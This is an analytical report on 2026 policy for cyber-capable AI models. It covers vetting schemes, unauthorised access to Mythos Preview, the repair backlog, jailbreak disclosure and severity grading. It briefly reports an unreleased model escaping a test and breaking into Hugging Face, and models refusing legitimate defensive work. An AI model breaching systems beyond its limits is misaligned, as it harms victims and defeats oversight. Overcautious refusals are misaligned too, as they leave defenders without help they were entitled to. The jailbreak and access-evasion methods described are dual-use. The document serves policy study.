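A developer can also give defenders the results of a model's work without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model. Since August, businesses have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and lists flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. The tool gives them no way to ask for an exploit.

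A scanning tool that gives users a list of software flaws instead of a conversation with the model removes most opportunities for a jailbreak. But the list can also help attackers. Anthropic intends the tool for code that customers own, yet a customer could copy a widely used open-source program into its own collection and scan that. The tool would then reveal flaws in software that runs on other people's machines, and an attacker could use a different model to exploit them.

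### What happens in the extra time

According to Anthropic, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. This is weaker support for giving defenders a head start than it seems, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix is installed, and the company said the bottleneck was now in verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws.

Suppose partners have found 10,000 flaws and maintainers fix 500 a month (an invented rate). With a six-month head start, 7,000 flaws would still be unfixed when attackers got a comparable model. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers using AI will outpace repairs.

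Anthropic replies that the model can also help with repairs. Many partners use it to write patches and check new code before release. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But at the time, the tool ran on Opus 4.8, a model available to everyone, so those repairs didn't depend on restricted access to a stronger model.

Restricting access also gives developers time to improve safeguards, and the record on this is better. In April, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before applying them to models like Mythos. Two months later, it had classifiers it trusted enough to release Fable 5.

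### How the vetting schemes work

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself. The April announcement named the launch partners, but not the more than 40 other organisations that got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. For the expansion in June, it looked for organisations whose software is so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and required each to meet security standards before getting access.

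Anthropic's other scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, takes applications. When it began in April, it relaxed the safeguards only on Anthropic's ordinary models. AppSec Santa (2026), a site for security practitioners, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the larger version that replaced the original on 6 October, with three tiers that all include Mythos models.

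The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals. Applicants show a government photo ID, describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. Red Team Access, which covers authorised attacks and exploit development, is open only to organisations. They need background checks on staff and evidence of expertise, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

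Much of this relies on the applicant's word. Organisations attest that they have the required security controls, and in-house and government test teams confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. The published requirements don't include contacting the owner of every target. Anthropic uses monitoring to catch some of what the application process misses, so it normally requires members to let it retain their data and have people review automated warnings. Organisations with an exemption can use the models without data retention.

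OpenAI developed its scheme in parallel. In late April, it limited a hacking model to verified defenders, after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access it offered in May. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for vetted users wrote it. When the user asked to run the exploit against a live system, the vetted version also refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and hadn't meant to make it much more capable than GPT-5.5.

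OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is open to adults and organisations for defensive work, and Daybreak Red only to organisations. Approval doesn't relax anything until an administrator turns on the access and the user selects it for a request. Members may not resell access or build it into products for customers.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic at the entry level. It keeps the standard safeguards on its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue members, while Anthropic relaxes some safeguards on Mythos 5.2 for anyone with Defense Access.

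| Scheme | Who can get in | What the developer checks | What it logs | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 50 selected organisations in April, about 200 by June | Importance of their software; security standards | Not stated for Mythos Preview; 30 days of traffic for Mythos 5 | A model for finding flaws and testing systems |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, type of work, login security | Data retention, with some exemptions | Fewer blocks on analysing malware and confirming flaws |
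| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Also background checks and evidence of expertise | Same | Authorised attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Also a detailed review with the US government | Same | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity, intended use | Data retention unless OpenAI agrees otherwise | Fewer refusals on some models |
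| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Also security expertise | Same | Fewer refusals on the newest models; some specialised hacking models |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | About 20 companies | Not stated; the government approved the companies | Flagged activity can lead to a review of the account | Early access, in some cases with relaxed safeguards |

All these schemes are for computer security. Anthropic's scheme keeps the biology safeguards in place at every tier, so the biology classifier still blocks a virologist who passes the checks for hacking tools.

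### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The Information reported on 25 June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written a memo describing plans for a limited release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) then cited a source who said that the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy had requested the limit. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

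The preview began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had individually approved about 20 companies, a stricter process than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI says only that it had told the government which partners were participating. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards.

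Unlike the vetting schemes, this restriction was mainly meant to gain time for testing. OpenAI planned from the start to release the same models to everyone within weeks, and did so in July. The delay was of some use because OpenAI worked before the launch to block the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found.

The limit also covered more than the danger seemed to require. It applied to all three versions of the model, including Terra, which OpenAI described as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. But OpenAI also reported that every version got better at hacking with more time to reason, which may have worried officials. The company objected that the process shouldn't become the norm because it keeps good tools from defenders and others. In Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Altman says it is not "quite the process that we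 think is optimal".

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Anthropic became more cautious about releasing models during the summer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company didn't plan to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos. By September, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned some pretraining researchers to safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

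In an essay on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. He also announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January, at least six weeks late. The release pause and the training delay concern different models, though Johnson treats them as one decision. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay doesn't affect models already on sale.

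In June, Anthropic argued against withdrawing Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that its layered safeguards reduced the model's risks to about the level of others already on the market. It aimed to keep any jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect misuse quickly.

That position is compatible with the pause. Withdrawing a model interrupts work that people already depend on, while delaying a launch only makes them wait for something new. A more capable model also does more damage each time a classifier misses something, so safeguards that were adequate for Fable 5 could be inadequate for its successors. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block a release through a transparent process set out in law, and objected that the order didn't follow one.

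Outsiders can't check the standard Anthropic applied. In June, Anthropic warned that the government's standard would essentially stop new releases across the industry, but within months it had stopped some of its own releases under its own standard. The passage Johnson quotes doesn't say how the classifiers performed or what result would end the pause. Perhaps the new models were much more dangerous, or Anthropic had come to doubt classifiers that it would have accepted in June. Its position in November most resembles the one it took in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public until it could build better safeguards.

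*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, calls Anthropic's record on costly decisions mixed and says outside pressure sometimes forces such decisions in ways that aren't obvious. Investors didn't seem to mind the pause. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the essay appeared, though the essay also covered much else.

### How restricted access fails

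The list of approved users tends to grow, because the argument for helping defenders applies to far more than the first 50 organisations. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. If each partner had a hypothetical 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one such failure in a given year would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. A longer list is also harder to check. The South Korean telecommunications firm that reportedly worried US officials was among the later additions to Anthropic's list.

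People who aren't on the approved list may get in through a supplier. Bloomberg News broke the best-documented case on 21 April, and the other accounts draw on its reporting. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get it. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the forum members had the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

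The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) adds that one member was an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

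The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, so the known harm was small. But it had access to the model for two weeks before the story came out, and Bloomberg reported that it still had access then. Restricted access has an exposure window too. Anthropic could close this one by cutting off the group's access, because the group had no copy of the model's weights. But Anthropic first had to find out about the group, just as it has to find out about a jailbreak before patching it.

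Stolen and resold accounts are another way around vetting. In the cases from Anthropic's September report, the French-speaking activist used stolen keys, and the platform behind the chikungunya request passed access on to other people. Neither case seems to have involved a vetted security account, but such an account would be more useful to a thief because it has looser safeguards. To guard against theft, OpenAI checks whether individual applicants use hardware security keys, physical devices that a thief can't copy over the internet. Anthropic makes organisations replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen one works. A thief could still do harm in that time, since a model can write an exploit in half an hour.

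None of these measures stops an approved employee who decides to misuse the model. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce the risk, and the logs may identify the person afterwards. But a dishonest tester's requests can look exactly like requests made for approved work, and Anthropic has already relaxed the classifiers that would have blocked them.

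## The case for wide availability

Supporters of wide availability think that restricted access mostly hinders honest users, because serious attackers have other options. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, set out the fullest version of this view in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* on 1 July 2026, the day Fable 5 came back. Saxe (2026) argues that developers should make their strongest hacking abilities widely available in hosted models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He relies on quick reactions to misuse as much as Anthropic does, but would block much less in advance.

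His case, including what others have added, depends on four claims: that defenders gain more than attackers from the same tool, that attackers already have substitutes, that a monitored model is a poor tool for committing crimes, and that restriction favours large firms and slows repairs.

### Who gains more from the same tool

Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they release it. He expects them to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing. A skilled, well-funded team of attackers can break into any organisation by traditional means, so it has less reason to change its methods.

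That last point applies only to the best attackers, and a model probably helps mediocre ones more. Many defenders are losing because they lack staff and money, and those shortages also make them slow to adopt new tools.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks attackers have the advantage for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his reasoning from September. Automated tools do well when success is clear, and an exploit either works or it doesn't, but defensive work often has no such signal. Defenders also have to act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step.

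Saxe and Chismon are partly talking about different work. A company that scans its code before release isn't changing a live system, and its tests will often catch a repair that breaks something. Chismon's objection applies more to installing fixes and responding to intrusions. Wide availability should therefore help software makers sooner than it helps a hospital that runs their software.

### What attackers use instead

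There is good evidence that attackers have substitutes for closed frontier models. The best open-weight models in mid-2026 were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and they can be much cheaper. AISI put the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar skill, on tasks that both solved every time. Saxe adds that attackers can remove an open model's refusals and train it further for hacking, which could make it more useful to them than a closed one. Underground markets also sell jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

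But the researchers who spoke to Axios listed restricted access among the barriers that had kept criminals from adopting AI, which suggests that restricting access worked for a while. The substitutes may also be weakest at finding and exploiting flaws, the skill that made Mythos notorious. Lawfare cites an evaluation in which the open model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with closed models of its time on structured security tasks, but not as good at that skill.

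Attackers made more use of such substitutes in the autumn. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running automated hacking software, originally designed for authorised testing, on cheap open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers. Artex, the most prominent of these programs, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. Martin gives no figures for the size of the increase, or for how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access.

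Vetting Fable 5's users or taking it offline could not have stopped an attacker with a downloaded model, so the rise supports Saxe's claim about substitutes. The rise fits less well with his reassurance in July that "the sky is not falling". Still, the NCSC said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

If so, most victims were exposed for reasons other than lacking a frontier model. Saxe's own list of urgent repairs includes login pages without two-factor authentication, administration pages open to the internet, and software with publicly known flaws, all of which an organisation can fix without Mythos.

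The resellers count against his claim that attackers won't rely heavily on closed models because developers monitor them. Some attackers evidently find hosted models worth paying for, and resellers hide the attackers' identities. Many of the attackers in Anthropic's September report also used Claude. The public is still better off if an attacker uses a hosted model that someone is monitoring. Anthropic could warn victims of the 2025 espionage campaign because it saw the traffic, but no developer sees what people do with a downloaded copy.

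Saxe's claims are also in tension with each other. If open models are nearly as good as closed ones, defenders can use them too, and lose little when a developer restricts a closed model. If closed models are much better, defenders lose a lot from restrictions, but a jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. His argument works best when defenders use the closed models freely and attackers avoid them, so it depends heavily on how well the monitoring works.

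He goes further than most by urging American developers to publish stronger open-weight models, although he accepts that attackers would use them without being observed. He worries more that democracies will come to run most of their AI on models under indirect Chinese control, and that these models would then execute commands on the democracies' production servers.

### The open letter against the withdrawal

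Two days after the government's June order, a group led by Alex Stamos sent an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections," asked them to lift the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to SC Media. By the next day about 100 people had signed, according to Fortune. They included academics and employees of Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom, Google and the security firm Sophos. A day later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150.

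The signatories called it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders "without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing rapidly, and pointed to the growing abilities of Chinese models. Stamos told Axios that the order had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Someone could agree with this and still support withdrawing a model over a serious jailbreak, or a vetting scheme that gives defenders what they need. The letter is stronger evidence of security professionals' views on this order than on restricted access in general.

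It also predicted harm that nobody could yet have measured. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director whom thezvi quotes, said the order would cut short a period in which companies were using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. More than 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many repairs the interruption delayed or how many attacks it made possible.

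If Stamos is right, the order had a commercial effect. He told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the US and arranging to run open-weight models. They may keep those arrangements long after the original model returns.

### Security work that safeguards block

Defenders can lose time even when a model is online, because its safeguards may block legitimate work. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, gives the example of a model that won't unscramble malware so an analyst can see what the malware does. The analyst then has to do the work by hand, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

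Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response, though Bianco doesn't say by how long. He adds that most organisations don't have the expertise to switch at short notice.

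techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer's blog post from November, describes a more ordinary case. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line repair, and then the safeguards stopped it. He could have applied for access with fewer blocks, but he objected to waiting several days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention. He used GLM 5.3 instead, which confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the repair.

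Both accounts are credible, but neither shows how often this happens. The available measurements mostly cover test performance, such as Mercor's finding that Fable 5 became much worse at diagnosing faults after the June patch. They don't show how many repairs people abandon, or how much longer an investigation takes when a model refuses to help. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse. If enough teams published their results, the size of the problem would be much clearer.

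In both cases the defenders finished the work with an open model, so they mainly suffered delay and inconvenience. The open model might not have handled a harder flaw. Both also ended up relying on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the kind of dependence Saxe warns about. Running it on servers elsewhere keeps the data away from the developer but doesn't rule out hidden behaviour learned in training.

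There is less evidence for the claim that restriction favours large firms. It is plausible, because a big company has staff to complete an application while a lone engineer may give up, as this one did. He also suspects that Anthropic wants regulation that would keep out its competitors, but offers no evidence. A better argument is that Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 selected organisations in April, and individuals could not apply for a Mythos model until October.

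### More flaws found than fixed

Defenders have fallen far behind on repairing the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
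| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, and some of these may be false alarms. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, far fewer than Anthropic's 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic included every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. By VulnCheck's measure, maintainers fixed 15 more flaws between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible ones. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which Cornelißen thinks explains its sharp tone, but he found its individual numbers correct.

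Both counts probably understate how much defenders have gained. They omit the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic added more than 60% of the ledger's entries after early September, so many maintainers have had only weeks to respond.

The first delay is in checking what the model found, which people have to do before maintainers can act. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked" on this work. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings, and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic has therefore begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

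The results were poor for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 25 with a published verdict by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Maintainers have also had to read duplicate reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the company lowered several of its totals in November after finding that many reports duplicated its other findings.

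AI can write repairs too, but people have to check those as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws, using the looser safeguards that vetted defenders get. Both models had a low rate of complete fixes, which closed every known route for an attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Some repairs passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Simpler flaws may well be easier to fix, but reducing refusals wasn't enough to produce reliable repairs for these six.

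Well-staffed projects can repair much faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in October. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. That is compatible with the NCSC's warning three weeks later, because the attackers it described were using old weaknesses. Saxe's claim that defenders gain more from AI is therefore most convincing for projects with people to review and install the repairs. A small project with a long queue of reports would probably gain more from another paid maintainer than from wider access to a model that finds flaws.

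### Making use of a short lead

Supporters of restricted access can reply that defenders don't need to fix everything before attackers catch up. If they use a lead of four to seven months to fix the worst flaws in the most widely used software, an equally capable open model will later find much less to exploit. But they have to know which flaws are the worst, and maintainers get little help in deciding where to start when nine in ten reports are marked critical or high in severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude gave those ratings to 91.5% of its findings, while maintainers gave them to 51.3%.

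The length of the lead is also uncertain. AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December, two AI models had solved the hardest simulated hacking test that AISI has built. If open models take longer to match that result, defenders will have more time to prepare.

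OpenAI proposes getting strong tools to defenders during this period, which it calls the "defender's window". *The defender's window is closing* identifies two advantages for defenders. They can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models before attackers have open ones that are as good. OpenAI wants organisations to have agents continuously find flaws, investigate them in isolated environments and prepare tested fixes for review. Because so many of the repairs in Mierczuk and colleagues' experiment failed, reviewers will need to know the code well.

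OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan calls for "controlled acceleration", which would quickly give advanced abilities to trusted defenders, including government agencies, banks, software makers and critical infrastructure operators, while keeping the safeguards and monitoring. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasts this with Anthropic's tighter control, though the two companies' vetting schemes have since become fairly similar.

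*Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including both of these and Google, signed an open letter in August warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. In the text OpenAI published, the signatories ask AI developers to provide funding, training and hands-on support as well as access, especially for critical infrastructure operators with few resources. If the companies pay for it, such help would do more to reduce the repair backlog than access alone.

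OpenAI's plan is much narrower than Saxe's. It depends on vetting defenders and on closed models staying ahead of open ones. Saxe's argument for wide access gets stronger as open models catch up. Defenders also may not need the very best model. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the specific tool matters less than getting capable AI to defenders. If he is right, a developer could hold back its most dangerous model for a few months and still help most defenders with an older one.

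### Why the argument doesn't carry over to biology

Saxe writes only about computer security, and most of the advantages he lists are missing in biology. A software company can find and remove flaws in its own code before an attacker sees them, but nobody can do that for the human body, and more computing power doesn't remove the long wait for a vaccine. AISI also cautions that its hacking results don't apply to other abilities, so anyone who argues that attackers already have substitutes in biology needs separate evidence.

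The developer of a hosted model can loosen its cybersecurity classifiers and leave its biology classifiers unchanged, as Anthropic does for vetted security users. This is much harder with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it for its hacking skills also gets any biology knowledge it contains. Saxe doesn't discuss this problem when he urges American developers to publish stronger open-weight models, and it is a more serious objection to his proposal than anything in the autumn's evidence on hacking.

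## Reporting jailbreaks, grading them and choosing a response

Supporters of wide access and supporters of restricted access both expect developers to react quickly when somebody gets past their safeguards. Developers can't react to a jailbreak they don't know about, so the argument for patching assumes that they learn of jailbreaks early. They find out from their own logs, testers they hire or invite, outside reports, and public posts. They then have to judge how serious the jailbreak is and whether the model can stay online.

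### What developers can learn from their logs

Attackers don't report jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons. A developer can discover this kind of use only from its own records, unless a researcher happens to find the same technique.

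That is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days despite the "real costs" to the company, according to its *Statement on US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

After someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can also search the past month's logs for earlier uses of the technique to find out whether attackers already have it. Companies that sell installed software can rarely do this, because their products run on their customers' machines.

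Keeping logs for 30 days is more useful for investigating hacking than biological weapons work. When a user builds an exploit in an afternoon, the whole conversation stays in the logs for a month. If someone spreads questions about a biological weapon evenly over 90 days, a search of the logs on any one day can find at most a third of them. The developer then depends more on classifiers that flag individual exchanges as they happen.

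Some businesses won't let a developer store their conversations. In September, Anthropic announced a system for them that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The system entered public beta in November. It helps customers spot misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). That should help a company with a stolen access key or a dishonest employee, but it would probably help much less if the customer were the attacker.

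### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In August 2026 they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete arrangements for receiving jailbreak reports.

| Developer | Where a researcher can report | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
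| Anthropic, for the same weapons | Bug bounty | Same |
| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | Open programme, since July | No payment and no NDA; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | No promise to act on a report |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Its bounty excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Any disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |

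Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty but gives an email address for reporting them, and its page on voluntary commitments lists another address for ordinary users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate their case when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak.

Having an email address for reports doesn't guarantee a substantive reply, though. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

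Invited testers can report jailbreaks more easily. Anthropic gives accepted bounty participants free access to its latest model with the live classifiers and lets them report at any time. But Gleave says developers who listen to FAR.AI still dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee they will act.

Google objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because it thinks fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. That is a weak reason not to take reports, because even if the underlying weakness takes years to fix, a developer can use one good example to retrain a classifier, as Peng and colleagues did in their experiments.

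Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from accepting jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report leaves less of a record. This motive is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unacknowledged.

### What researchers may tell other people

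Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's nondisclosure terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the other companies.

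There is still a good reason for some secrecy. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software lets users protect themselves and presses the company to fix it. Users of a hosted model can't install anything to protect themselves, and the victims of a biological attack probably wouldn't be users. If a developer can't fix a weapons jailbreak within the usual few months, publishing the prompt would mostly help attackers.

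Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal largely allows for this. An NDA would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already allows much of this for hacking, in a programme it set up just after the government forced Fable 5 offline. Developers could probably do the same for biology, where a missed warning could do far more harm.

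Many researchers who dislike the terms instead post their jailbreaks on X, where the developer and attackers can see them at the same time. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them and notify every affected developer. It would also publish how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak, which outsiders currently have almost no way of knowing. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process for software flaws. FLARE-AI still depends on developers agreeing to take part.

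Developers therefore have some control over whether defenders learn of jailbreaks early. They can hear about new findings much sooner by offering researchers better terms. But they have to rely on monitoring to find jailbreaks that only attackers know about, and a careful attacker can make that difficult.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only hacking. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

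| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
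| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. A technique's capability gain is lower if it produces many false leads that only an expert can sort out.

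The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and one that only gets a textbook example of SQL injection as CJS-0.

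The total sets a minimum level. Graders can't lower the level, but they can raise it, for example if no fix is possible soon or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the scoring works. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw and nothing else. The scores below are invented, on the assumption that every axis goes up to 4, as capability gain does.

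| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | not scored |
| Discoverability | 1 | not scored |
| Total | 8 | 0 |

The model's output is identical in both cases, but the jailbreak drops to informational because other tools have caught up.

The 2021 total is only half of the maximum because a technique that works on a single vulnerability gets no points for breadth. Yet the output would have let an attacker break into a huge number of systems. Graders could use their judgement to correct this by raising the level, since Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

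### How other scales compare

Software companies have graded flaws for about two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) separates the properties of a flaw that stay constant from those that change over time or depend on where the software runs. Many organisations used only the constant properties.

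Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was about as good as choosing at random. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Companies using EPSS could reduce their risk as much as with CVSS for an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines and uses a decision framework instead.

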